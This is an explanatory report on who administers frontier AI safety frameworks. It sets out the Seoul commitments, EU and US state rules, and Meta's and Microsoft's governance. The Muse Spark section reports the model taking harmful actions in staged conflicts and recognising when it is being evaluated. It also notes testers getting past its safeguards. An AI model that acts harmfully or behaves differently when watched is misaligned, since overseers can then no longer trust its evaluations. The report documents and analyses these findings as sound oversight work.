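# Who runs the frontier safety frameworks at Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Chinese AI developers

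## What running a frontier safety framework involves

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its most capable models for catastrophic risks and when it will hold a model back. The usual concerns are that a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, carry out large cyberattacks, or escape its developer's control. The documents have different titles, but they generally centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises extra safeguards or a halt.

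People have to apply the thresholds by deciding whether a new model needs testing, running the tests and judging the results, and they may have to tell a product team to delay its launch. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have well-known teams or officers for this. Meta, xAI (SpaceXAI since July 2026), Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers have no unit as prominent, and outsiders know far less about who does the work there.

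### The Seoul commitments

Companies began voluntarily publishing frameworks in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Most of the later frameworks followed a pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen organisations had agreed to it, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and one Chinese developer, Zhipu.ai. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. By March 2025 four more companies had joined, and METR counted twelve that had published frameworks.

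AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archived copy of the pledge, which has eight parts. In the first five, signatories promise to assess their models' risks, set thresholds, explain how they will stay within them and, in the extreme case, not develop or deploy a model at all. In the sixth, they promise to adhere to the first five by, among other things, "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". In the seventh, they promise to explain publicly how they carry out the first six, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. They should share any details they withhold on those grounds with trusted parties such as their home governments.

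Together, the sixth and seventh parts amount to a promise to publish some account of who does the work and with what resources. The promise is loose because the signatories did not define "sufficient", fix a form for the account or attach a penalty. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025), a paper on the commitments, is more specific about what such an account could contain: which internal groups and outside bodies are assigned to test a model, what resources and support they have, and how many weeks or months they get.

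### Six questions and one invented model

Framework administration, the work of carrying a framework out, comes down to six questions:

1. Who triggers an assessment?
2. Who runs the tests?
3. Who sets the risk level?
4. Who approves release?
5. Who checks the others?
6. Who publishes the results and revises the framework?

The most detailed public guide to the work is the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary European Union code. The example of an invented model, Heron, whose developer follows the chapter, shows where the effort goes.

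Heron finishes its main training run in March. The run used three times the computing power of the previous model, so an automatic alert opens an assessment. Under the Code, developers choose such trigger points themselves, by computing power, stage of development, number of users or similar measures. They run light tests at each one and a full assessment at least before the model goes on the market. The alert takes almost no labour, but the next decision is harder. In June, engineers give Heron a web browser and more time to reason about each problem. Heron can now do things it could not do in March, and somebody has to decide whether the change calls for a new assessment. A developer may also classify a model as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed, if the new model scores no higher on light benchmarks and has no known feature that would raise the risk. This early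 judgement can remove much of the later work, because the developer then need not bring in outside evaluators or publish a summary of its findings.

Testing needs the most people. Heron's developer needs experts in biology, computer security and the ways a model might evade control, and engineers to build and run the tests. Samwald and colleagues suggest a doctorate, a widely used evaluation method or three years' relevant work as signs of competence. They consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods. The testers should also have the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because a refusal reveals little about ability. Heron first answers 40% of a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions. An engineer reads the transcripts and finds that in a fifth of the runs Heron refused or its software crashed. Without those runs, the score is 50%. A smaller or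 more hurried team would have reported 40%. The team then organises red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make Heron behave dangerously, and an uplift study, which compares how well volunteers do a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task with and without the model. For the study, the team must recruit and supervise the volunteers and grade their work.

Somebody must still judge what level of risk a score of 50% represents. The threshold in the developer's framework is "significant help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon", and two specialists disagree about whether Heron has crossed it. One thinks that practical laboratory skill is still the obstacle, while the other thinks that Heron's advice replaces much of that skill. The judgement is needed twice, first for Heron without safeguards (the pre-mitigation assessment) and then for the residual risk that remains once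 filters and trained refusals are in place. The Code's signatories must define measurable levels of capability in advance and leave a safety margin for weak testing, later improvements and safeguards that fail. Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, point out that developers still choose how much risk is acceptable, although criteria fixed beforehand stop them from relaxing the limit just before a launch. Fixed criteria do less to constrain how people interpret the evidence, so whoever decides what "significant help" means has a good deal of the power.

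Approval may take a single meeting. The testers want two more weeks to attack Heron's filters, but the head of product has announced a launch in eleven days. Under the Code, the developer may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess again. Whether that happens depends on who makes the final decision and whether that person hears the testers' doubts in full.

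Someone outside the chain should then ask questions such as whether the team tested the same version that customers received and whether the filters were running on the first day. Outside evaluators help with part of this, and signatories must use them unless the model counts as similarly safe or an early search finds nobody qualified. But to tell whether the company followed its own procedure, an outsider needs access to minutes, emails and staff as well as the model.

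The last job is reporting, and it recurs. Heron's developer sends a full report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models, and publishes an account of Heron's safety tests, usually called a model report. Staff watch how people use Heron after release. They update the full report at least every six months while Heron is among the company's most capable models, unless nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model is less than a month away. They also review the framework once a year, including any failures by the company to follow it.

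### Units, owners and lines of defence

A company can staff this work with a preparedness unit, a dedicated team whose main job is to assess catastrophic risks under the framework. Its specialists maintain the tests between launches, so they do not start afresh with every model, and its head recommends a risk level to the company's leaders. Outsiders also know whom to ask about the work, and they notice when the head leaves. Leaders can still overrule the unit, and if it designs, runs and grades its own tests, someone else needs to check them. A company without a unit may have just as many people doing this work across its security, research, legal and product teams, but it risks becoming nobody's main job.

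Large companies have an older term, "risk owner", for a person who is personally accountable for managing a particular risk. They usually choose someone whose own work creates the risk, such as a head of research, because that person can change the work. But this also gives reason to doubt the owner's judgment of the risk. For example, a head of product with a launch date to meet has reason to hope for reassuring test results.

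The standard remedy is to set up three lines of defence. Owners and their staff form the first. The second, often a risk or compliance department, sets rules for the first and monitors it without sharing its commercial targets. The third, internal audit, examines the other two and reports to the board of directors, so that the executives it inspects cannot suppress its findings. The board, or one of its committees, oversees all three lines but seldom sees a test result unless someone brings it one.

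Samwald and colleagues wrote this scheme into the Code. In their model arrangement, a board committee has oversight, executives such as the head of research or product own the risks, and a chief audit executive or similar person gives the board assurance. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the process. This executive's duties include conducting the risk assessments, and they must not also run research or product development. A company that adopts the whole arrangement is presumed to have divided responsibility properly. It may choose another division that suits its structure, and the Code requires less of small firms. The ban on combining the two executive jobs is the most demanding part, because it separates the third of the six questions from the commercial side of the fourth. It prevents the first and second lines from merging, as they do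 when one executive both sets the risk level and is responsible for the launch.

### What the law makes developers disclose

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework on ten topics and comply with it. The ninth topic is governance, which requires only that the company describe how it approaches "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". A description of a committee could be enough. The company need not name an officer, count its testers or state a budget. Its model reports must summarise the risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, but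 SB 53 does not require them to cover the involvement of the company's own team.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. This gives companies a reason to be vague, because a promise of "appropriate internal review" is much harder to break than a promise of review by five named specialists.

SB 53 does mention safety staff in its whistleblower protections, which cover employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These employees may take serious concerns to the attorney general without reprisal. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding any officer or director accused in a report. The law suggests two ways to inform these employees of their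 rights. A company that chooses yearly written notice has to know who they are, but it need not tell the public how many there are. From 2027, the attorney general will produce an annual report on their disclosures, using anonymised and combined information.

New York came close to requiring more. The governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original version required developers to designate senior compliance personnel, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Legislators dropped that requirement and adopted California's ten topics, with one difference in wording. The frameworks section of the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements*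 (2026) requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. How much more this will lead them to disclose about governance is unclear until the state enforces it.

Under the amending bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, each large developer must file a statement naming three contacts for official inquiries and renew it at least every two years. The contacts may well be lawyers with no part in testing. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed but leave out the contact details, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

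The EU Code goes furthest on responsibility and resources, but mostly in what companies must tell the regulator. A signatory's framework must describe how the company allocates responsibility for assessing and reducing risk. Its management bodies must make sure that the people responsible get suitable staff, money, information and computing power. For each model, the full report must explain how the company decided to proceed and what access and resources its internal testers had. The AI Office receives the framework and the report essentially unredacted. Companies must publish only summaries, with sensitive commercial information removed, and only as far as the risks make publication necessary. The summary of a model report must cover results and safeguards but need not cover staffing. A company could publish more. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for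 a hypothetical developer and based mainly on the Code, has separate headings for responsibilities and resources.

Amazon and Microsoft are listed as signatories of the Code on the European Commission's official page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains all the duties just described. The list includes neither Meta nor any of the main Chinese developers, and Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta had declined to sign. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the EU's AI Act, the binding law behind the Code, and must prove their compliance by other means. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce that law against providers of general-purpose models, with powers to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine companies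 up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Public evidence about staff

Neither state law nor the Code requires a company to publish which teams tested a model, how many people they had and for how long, so outsiders have to work from other records.

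| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Framework text | The posts and committees to which a company assigns decisions | Whether anyone fills the post, or how much time they give it |
| Model reports | Which tests the company ran on a particular model, and sometimes who outside the company helped | How many employees ran them, or who disagreed with the conclusion |
| Author lists | Names of people who contributed | Whether a contributor worked for a year or an afternoon, and who had authority |
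| Job advertisements | A post the company wanted to fill, with its duties and sometimes its reporting line | Whether the company hired anyone, or how large the team already was |
| Departures | That a named person held a role, and sometimes why they left | Whether a successor took over the work |
| Court filings | Sworn statements and internal documents that a company would not otherwise release | Matters outside the dispute, or a balanced selection of the facts |
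| Securities filings | The formal duties of board committees, and risks the company reports to investors | The size of a small team inside a very large company |

The sources of these records have different incentives. A company writes its framework for regulators and the press, so it has an incentive to make the arrangements look orderly. It can be more candid about reporting lines in a job advertisement, because applicants need to know what they would do and for whom. Former employees know the most, but some leave angry and others have signed agreements that limit what they can say. Sworn testimony is harder to slant, though lawyers on each side choose the questions.

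A source's date matters as much as its candour. A framework published in February may assign a decision to an officer who resigns in August, and its text won't reflect the resignation. A job advertisement can mean that a team is growing or that its only specialist has just left. The most reliable findings come from records that a company produced for different purposes and that agree about the same months, such as an advertisement that describes a testing team and a model report that credits that team with the work.

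## Meta's two named officers

Meta assigns most of the administration of its framework to its Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, and its Director of Alignment and Risk, who works under him. Wang also runs the laboratory that builds Meta's models. The framework gives only the Director's title, but Summer Yue, a safety researcher at the laboratory, probably held the post in spring 2026.

Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, was the first to name the two officers as responsible decision-makers. Meta announced it the next day in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which mentions neither officer. The framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. It applies to a model that Meta expects to be more capable in one of these areas than its existing models, or that took at least 10^26 computing operations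 to train.

### Anticipating, evaluating and deciding

Meta divides the work into three stages. In the first, staff forecast what a new model will be able to do and how Meta will release it. They choose a "reference class" of comparable models and track the new one against it during training. They also hold workshops with specialists to develop threat scenarios describing how a model could help cause a catastrophe. Meta gives neither officer a specific task at this stage, but under section 2.3 the Director is responsible for executing the whole "lifecycle of risk assessment and mitigation".

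Meta is less clear about who triggers an assessment. Rising scores during training prompt further tests, but Meta has no fixed set of tests for every model. A model with a "non-material" modification keeps the risk level of the underlying model, while new tools that "materially increase capabilities" call for a new report. Meta does not name a post responsible for deciding which description fits a change such as Heron's web browser.

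In the second stage, staff typically test a version of the model without safeguards. The Chief AI Officer and the Director then assign one of three risk levels. Because they rate the model before mitigation, good filters should not lower the rating. A model can "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario if it is a material factor in the outcome, and "uniquely enable" one if it is the essential controlling factor. The last column of the table gives the main instruction from version 1.1 of the Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025).

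| Level | What puts a model there | What Meta must do under version 2 | Instruction in version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | It has relevant abilities but could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | It may release the model, with safeguards that depend on the test results and the type of release | Release |
| High | Its release could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Tighten security around the model, and release it only after tested safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower | Do not release |
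| Critical | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or release could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned setting | Take the same steps as for high, and continue development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" | Stop development |

Some of the boundaries are numerical. In cybersecurity, staff start with simple hacking puzzles and allow the model ten attempts at each. The model stays at moderate or lower unless its success rate reaches 75% in at least one category. If it does, the model gets a provisional rating of high, and Meta will not release it in that form until staff have tried it on harder tasks. Breaking into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alarm, for example, would confirm the high rating.

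Meta's published numbers for biology concern safeguards. Meta gives the example of requiring refusals or safe answers to at least 80% of requests on BioTIER, a test that includes information useful for developing biological weapons. The requirement falls to 40% under a typical range of adversarial attacks, so Meta could accept a system that gave unsafe answers to three in five adversarial requests, though it reserves the right to demand more where the risk is greater.

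At the critical level, one or both officers oversee tighter access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to copy it. Meta promises this protection only as far as it is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". It sets no such condition at the high level, even though the danger there is smaller.

Meta begins the third stage by assessing residual risk, usually through another threat-modelling exercise. Research or product teams review the result, joined by people from other disciplines "as needed". An officer can then request more tests, demand better safeguards or approve release. Meta also wants decisions to take account of a model's benefits, which it admits are hard to measure. The framework contains no method for weighing these benefits against a catastrophic risk.

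### Who has the final word

Section 2.1.3 gives the release decision to "the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk", which on its own would let the Director approve a model without consulting Wang. But section 2.3 requires "the approval of the Chief AI Officer" for deployment. Section 2.1.3 refers the reader to section 2.3, so the stricter rule probably applies, meaning that either officer can ask for more work but only the Chief AI Officer can release a model. Wang might also delegate some approvals to the Director. Meta does not explain how the two sections fit together.

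On either reading, the Chief AI Officer can approve a release without the Director's agreement. The Director has more influence over the risk level, because Meta assigns that decision to both officers. A Director who insisted on "high" could make Meta add and test safeguards before a launch. But Meta has no procedure for resolving a disagreement, and one officer supervises the other.

The Chief AI Officer must also ensure that the Director has enough people, money and computing power for "state-of-the-art risk mitigation and assessment". This is firmer than the Seoul promise of "sufficient resources" because it makes a particular executive responsible. But the Director then depends on the head of the laboratory for the means to test the laboratory's models. If a launch is late and computing power is short, that person decides whether to use it for training or safety tests.

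Complaints follow a similar route. In April 2026 Meta was still developing a protocol for employees to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wished. Every report would go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director. Wang would therefore receive any complaint that he had approved a model improperly. Meta promises protection from retaliation, but unlike SB 53's rules on sharing anonymous reports, the protocol as described makes no exception for an accused officer.

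### Checks outside the laboratory

Meta describes its wider system as a "Lines of Defense" model, with three checks beyond the two officers. One is a mandatory risk review for new launches across the company, which must show that risks are sufficiently mitigated and verify before launch that the safeguards are in place. It could catch a filter that engineers had promised but not switched on. Meta does not identify the reviewers or say whether they could stop a model that the Chief AI Officer had approved.

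The internal governance function periodically reviews risk management practices and oversees compliance by product teams. It comes closest to an independent second line of defence, and Meta promises it sufficient access and resources. Its value depends on details the framework omits, including who leads it, whom that person reports to and whether its staff examine individual risk ratings. If they don't, a periodic review could confirm that teams followed the process but miss a bad judgement about biology.

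The board of directors oversees "product and regulatory compliance". Meta does not assign frontier risk to a particular committee or require the officers to tell the board when they rate a model high or critical. Directors could ask about these ratings, but the framework sets no regular time for them to do so.

All three checks concern procedure more than the risk judgement itself, which stays with the two officers. Under the EU Code's model arrangement, the executive who conducts risk assessments must not also run research or product development. At Meta, the Director conducts them but answers to an executive who runs both research and product development. Meta did not sign the Code, so it did not accept that arrangement. Meta's choice can be defended because Wang can halt a launch by his own order, while a separate risk officer might have to persuade him, but its weakness is that he can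 also let a launch go ahead.

### What changed from version 1.1

Under version 1.1, "a leadership team" decided whether to release a model, and "senior-level decision-makers" approved the final judgement of how much the model would help an attacker. Meta named no members or head for either group. Version 2 names two offices that outsiders can hold responsible, which is the clearest improvement in its governance text. It also adds the promise of resources, the complaints protocol, and preparedness reports, Meta's name for its model reports.

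Meta gave milder labels to the consequences of a bad test result. "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations" at the critical level, and "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations" at the high level. The practical difference is smaller than the labels suggest, because under version 1.1, staff already had to reduce a high-risk model to moderate risk and could resume work on a critical model once they had found adequate safeguards. But version 1.1 also included a flat statement that Meta would not release a model externally if evaluations put it at high risk.

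The timing matters because Meta's new model, Muse Spark, reached the high risk level before safeguards were applied. Meta launched it on 8 April, one day after the date on version 2. Under the old text, critics could have argued that the launch broke the framework, and Meta could have replied that its safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. Under the new text, the launch does not break the framework on those grounds.

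Other changes made the framework stricter. Version 1.1 rated a model critical only if it would uniquely enable a threat scenario. Version 2 adds models whose further development could substantially contribute to one, and it includes loss of control as a new risk area. Version 1.1 also applied only to models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones, so if Meta had fallen behind its rivals, it could have argued that the framework covered none of its models. Under version 2, a model is covered if it is a clear advance on Meta's own.

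A small edit to the criteria for catastrophic outcomes may also matter. Both versions cover only outcomes that people could not already bring about with existing tools, but Version 2 specifies tools "without access to general-purpose AI". Meta therefore cannot dismiss a danger because a competitor's chatbot already offers the same help.

### Wang and the Director

Wang joined Meta in June 2025 as its first Chief AI Officer, according to *Alexandr Wang*, a profile on the company's website. In 2016 he founded Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, put him in charge of Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to *Mark Zuckerberg's memo explaining what Alexandr Wang will be running at Meta*. The organisation includes Meta's product teams, its older FAIR research laboratory, the teams that build its underlying models and a new laboratory for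 the next generation of models.

Wang was still Chief AI Officer in October 2026, when *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) described the investment of more than $100 billion that Zuckerberg had entrusted to him. Meta's chief financial officer had warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Few executives can have a stronger reason to want a model released. Wang does discuss the dangers in public, and in November he called for a fundamental rethink of how the industry develops advanced systems, according to *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

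The evidence that Summer Yue held the Director post is indirect. Meta's first report on Muse Spark, dated 28 April, gives her email address for correspondence. She was Director of Safety and Standards at Scale AI before she became a director at Meta's laboratory, according to *Summer Yue* on IQ.wiki, an online encyclopedia that deserves some caution. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox* refers to the laboratory's "director of safety and alignment", which is close to the framework's title but not identical. If Yue did hold the post, both officers came from Scale AI, which Wang had founded and led, and that shared history could encourage either candid conversation or deference.

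By July, the contact on Meta's next major report was Nathaniel Li. Meta may have changed its Director, or a different author may have handled enquiries, but a change of email address isn't enough to tell which.

### The Muse Spark reports

Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that Muse Spark was a closed model, available mainly through Meta's own assistant. Meta had let anyone download its earlier models. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated twenty days after the launch and runs to more than 150 pages. The testers used three versions: the bare model, a "helpful-only" version without alignment training, and the full Meta AI system with its filters. This distinction is especially useful at Meta because, according to Fortune, the company had admitted raising the benchmark scores of an earlier model, Llama 4, with specialised versions that it never released.

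| Domain or test | Muse Spark, April | Muse Spark 1.1, July | Meta's published limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological risk before safeguards | High | High | – |
| Cybersecurity risk before safeguards | Moderate or lower | High not ruled out | – |
| Loss-of-control risk | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | – |
| Cybench hacking challenges solved at first attempt | 65.4% | 92.9% | – |
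| BioTIER requests refused | 98.0% | 97.7% | At least 80% |
| MASK, a test of honesty under pressure | 89.1% | 95.7% | At least 40% |
| Agentic Misalignment, harmful actions in staged conflicts | 47.7% | 1.1% | At most 50% |

Muse Spark performed well above human experts in biological knowledge and in solving laboratory problems. It also scored 92% on tasks involved in carrying out an attack. An open-weight model that Meta does not name matched that score and did slightly better on biological threats, at 56.3% against 50.0%, so anyone who downloaded that model could already get some of this help. The officers still rated Muse Spark high because they could not rule out a substantial contribution to a threat scenario. This counts in their favour, since a lower rating would have spared Meta the work of proving its safeguards.

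The rating for cybersecurity was lower because Muse Spark lagged behind its rivals. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93.0% of the Cybench challenges, and Muse Spark completed none of the realistic attacks in a harder test called CyScenarioBench. The evidence on loss of control is more mixed. Muse Spark struggled to pursue a hidden goal without doing worse at its main task, which supports the moderate rating. But it took harmful actions in 47.7% of the Agentic Misalignment tests, while Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in none.

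Meta's illustrative limit for that test is 50%, and it applies only to models that have passed certain capability checkpoints. Muse Spark's result was barely within that limit. Meta published the limit when it launched the model, so outsiders cannot tell whether staff chose the number before they saw the result. CSET's argument for fixing criteria in advance applies only if the criteria came first.

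Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Muse Spark recognised evaluations more often than any model it had tested before. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in use. In Meta's follow-up, Muse Spark's output mentioned that it might be under test in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks and 2.0% from internal ones. Meta found that this awareness had some effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the launch decision. It also acknowledged that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make the whole evaluation look credible.

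An external team of human testers found a few ways around the safeguards, and Meta fixed most of them before launch. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* reports that Meta also used PropensityBench, which researchers at Maryland and Scale AI developed. This brought in academic methods, but it was not an independent examination, because Meta's scientists ran the test and Wang founded Scale AI.

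Meta's account of the decision is a few paragraphs long. The Chief AI Officer and the Director were "key decision-makers" for the risk ratings. They consulted the legal, policy, risk and compliance teams, and the review ended with agreement on the scope of the launch and "sign-off on the risk threshold determinations". Meta does not specify which officer approved the release, so the conflict between sections 2.1.3 and 2.3 remains. The governance section also omits the officers' names, the number of testers, the length of the review and any disagreements.

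Meta published two more reports that summer. In June, its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* assessed a version that coordinates several AI agents on one problem. The report kept the risk levels assigned to Muse Spark. The larger change came on 9 July with Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta also offered through a programming interface, so outside developers could build it into their own software and give it tools.

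Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) shows much better resistance to misuse and stronger hacking skills. Meta could no longer rule out a high cybersecurity risk before safeguards, but judged the residual risk moderate or lower in every area. In April, it had put off a full assessment of its most serious biological outcome, in which experts develop weapons with new properties, until a future release called for one. The July summary of biological results gives the two lesser outcomes a high rating but doesn't rate that one, even though the model was now open to outside developers.

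The governance section also shrank to a single paragraph in the July report. It refers to "oversight and decision-making processes" but doesn't mention either officer or the legal and compliance teams. Meta may have followed the same procedure as in April, but readers cannot check this from the July report, even though Meta promises in its framework that each report will detail the process behind the recommendation to release a model.

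In October Meta released another model family, Muse Wonder, with safeguards for agents that act on a user's behalf (Pogorelec, 2026, *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*). The framework calls for a preparedness report on any frontier model that Meta has trained from scratch or made materially more capable in a risk area.

### The team behind the reports

The April and July reports credit the same two groups, the "MSL Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team" and the "AI Security Team". MSL stands for Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta therefore has something close to a preparedness unit, though it is less well known than its counterparts at OpenAI or Anthropic. The first group's name suggests that it both assesses a model's dangers and works on alignment, which means making the model behave as intended. Combining the two lets people who find a fault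 help to fix it, but some staff may also be assessing a model they helped to shape.

PulseAugur's *Meta releases Muse Spark LLM after safety and risk assessment* reproduces the start of the author list from a research-paper version of the April report. One author, Felix Binder, works on the laboratory's alignment team, according to MATS's *Felix Binder*, a profile on the site of a research training programme. He studies model psychology and character, and is interested in shaping a model's values early in training. The report covers personality and general behaviour as well as catastrophic risk, so counting its authors would overstate the number of people who work on the framework.

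Meta has also advertised for research scientists to join a "Safety Alignment" team in the same laboratory. The duties include fine-tuning models to follow Meta's safety policies and building tools to evaluate and monitor them, so the same person might do both jobs. Meta withholds certain dangerous-capability, refusal and behaviour evaluations from the teams that train its models, as a safeguard against training models to pass those tests. How well this works depends on which employees Meta counts as training staff and which as alignment staff.

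In June 2026 the laboratory was expanding its security staff by hiring three founders of the start-up Virtue AI, Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, and other members of its team. Axios reported the hires in *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) after seeing an internal post. The group specialises in the security of AI agents, an area in which Muse Spark had tested poorly. The hires suggest that Meta was willing to spend money on a known weakness, but they do not show how many people test for biological or loss-of-control risks, or whether any of the new staff work for the Director.

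## Microsoft's company-wide approval process

Executives responsible for AI governance across Microsoft make the final decision on releasing a model, whereas at Meta the head of the laboratory that built the model decides. This puts some distance between the people who want a launch and the people who approve it. The February 2026 version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* does not assign the tests or the risk rating to any team. According to other company documents, a central AI Red Team tests the models Microsoft considers riskiest. The model cards for two of Microsoft's own models, from June and July 2026, give no risk level.

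### The joint board with OpenAI

Microsoft began reviewing frontier models jointly with OpenAI, whose models it builds into its products and offers to customers. The two companies set up processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021, according to Microsoft's (2023) account for the UK AI Safety Summit. They agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later deployment. Staff at both companies then recorded how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, drawing on adversarial tests and sometimes on outside evaluations. Several models, including GPT-4, went through this process.

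After the joint review, Microsoft did its own review of the model inside a product, where filters and added instructions could change its behaviour. Before release, it checked that these safeguards worked.

The board was an early version of what companies later promised in their published frameworks, and it made two companies look at the same evidence. But both stood to gain from a launch, and in describing the board, Microsoft did not give its thresholds, name its members or explain how disagreements would be settled.

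Microsoft's 2026 framework does not mention the board, so it is unclear whether the board still meets. The framework covers models that Microsoft develops and other companies' models that it substantially fine-tunes, so it appears not to cover an OpenAI model that Microsoft offers unchanged. Testing such a model for catastrophic risk would depend on OpenAI's framework and on any joint review that still takes place. Microsoft still reviews the products it builds the model into.

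### From screening to a risk level

The framework dates from February 2025, and Microsoft revised it a year later. The process begins with a "leading indicator assessment", which uses general benchmarks to pick out models for closer study. The benchmarks cover general reasoning, science and mathematics, long documents, spatial understanding, autonomy and tool use, and advanced software engineering. Microsoft treats strength in these areas as a precursor to more dangerous abilities. A benchmark qualifies only if the best models typically score below 70% on it, so staff have to keep finding new ones as models improve.

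Staff screen a model during pre-training, the first phase of learning from data, and again when that phase ends. They repeat the screening after post-training, which shapes the model's behaviour, and before deployment. After deployment, they screen it at least every six months to catch capability gains from fine-tuning and new tools. The developer of Heron, the invented model, would have four chances to notice its growing abilities before launch. If engineers added a web browser after launch, up to six months could pass before anyone tested the effect, unless someone judged the browser a material change in Heron's risks.

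Microsoft screens any model that is subject to the frontier rules of the EU, California or New York. It also screens any model, its own or another company's, that it fine-tunes with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) instead covered any model pre-trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that Microsoft's teams were optimising for frontier capabilities or expected to have them. The EU's legal threshold is lower, at 10^25 operations, so it probably covers more large models. But Microsoft dropped the criterion based on its engineers' expectations, which could have caught a smaller model with unusual abilities.

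The 2025 version also defined frontier capabilities as a significant jump beyond the best existing performance in one of the six areas, or performance beyond the frontier in most of them. The 2026 version still requires a deeper assessment of "any model demonstrating frontier capabilities", but no longer defines the term. Whoever reads the screening results now has more discretion over which models get the deeper assessment.

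The deeper assessment has three parts:

- **Capability evaluation.** Testers measure whether the model has a dangerous ability, using adversarial tests among other methods. They record their assumptions and any doubts about whether the tests are valid.
- **Capability elicitation.** They try to get the most out of the model by fine-tuning it, improving its prompts, giving it tools or having several agents work together. They should also allow for the resources that a realistic attacker would have.
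- **Holistic risk assessment.** They may consider factors outside the model, including how much it adds to the tools and open-weight models that people already have.

The results determine a pre-mitigation score of low, medium, high or critical for each dangerous capability. The holistic part could lower that score in two ways. Assessors may consider "potential system-level mitigations", so a lenient assessor could give credit for planned filters even though the score is supposed to exclude them. Assessors could also score a new model lower because, as open-weight models improve, a model with the same abilities adds less to what attackers already have. Meta ruled out that second argument in its framework.

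Microsoft defines the levels in words, with no numerical pass marks. The table paraphrases the three levels above low.

| Capability | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Gives an expert some help with a known threat | Gives an expert meaningful help with a novel threat, or someone with a general scientific education meaningful help with a known one | Gives an expert meaningful help with a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a known one much easier for a low-skilled person |
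| Offensive cyber operations | Partly automates target selection and planning for simple attacks | Gives a low- to medium-skilled attacker meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Gives a low-skilled attacker meaningful help in exploiting major vulnerabilities, or gives experts new ways into hardened targets |
| Advanced autonomy | Completes tasks worth a few hours of human labour, with help on complex errors | Completes a range of general tasks worth several days of labour and corrects complex errors, or completes the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level | Fully automates AI research and development at a fraction of the human cost |

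Microsoft's low level for weapons includes a model that "does not respond" to relevant questions. This fits poorly with the elicitation stage, because such a model may be able to answer but refuse to.

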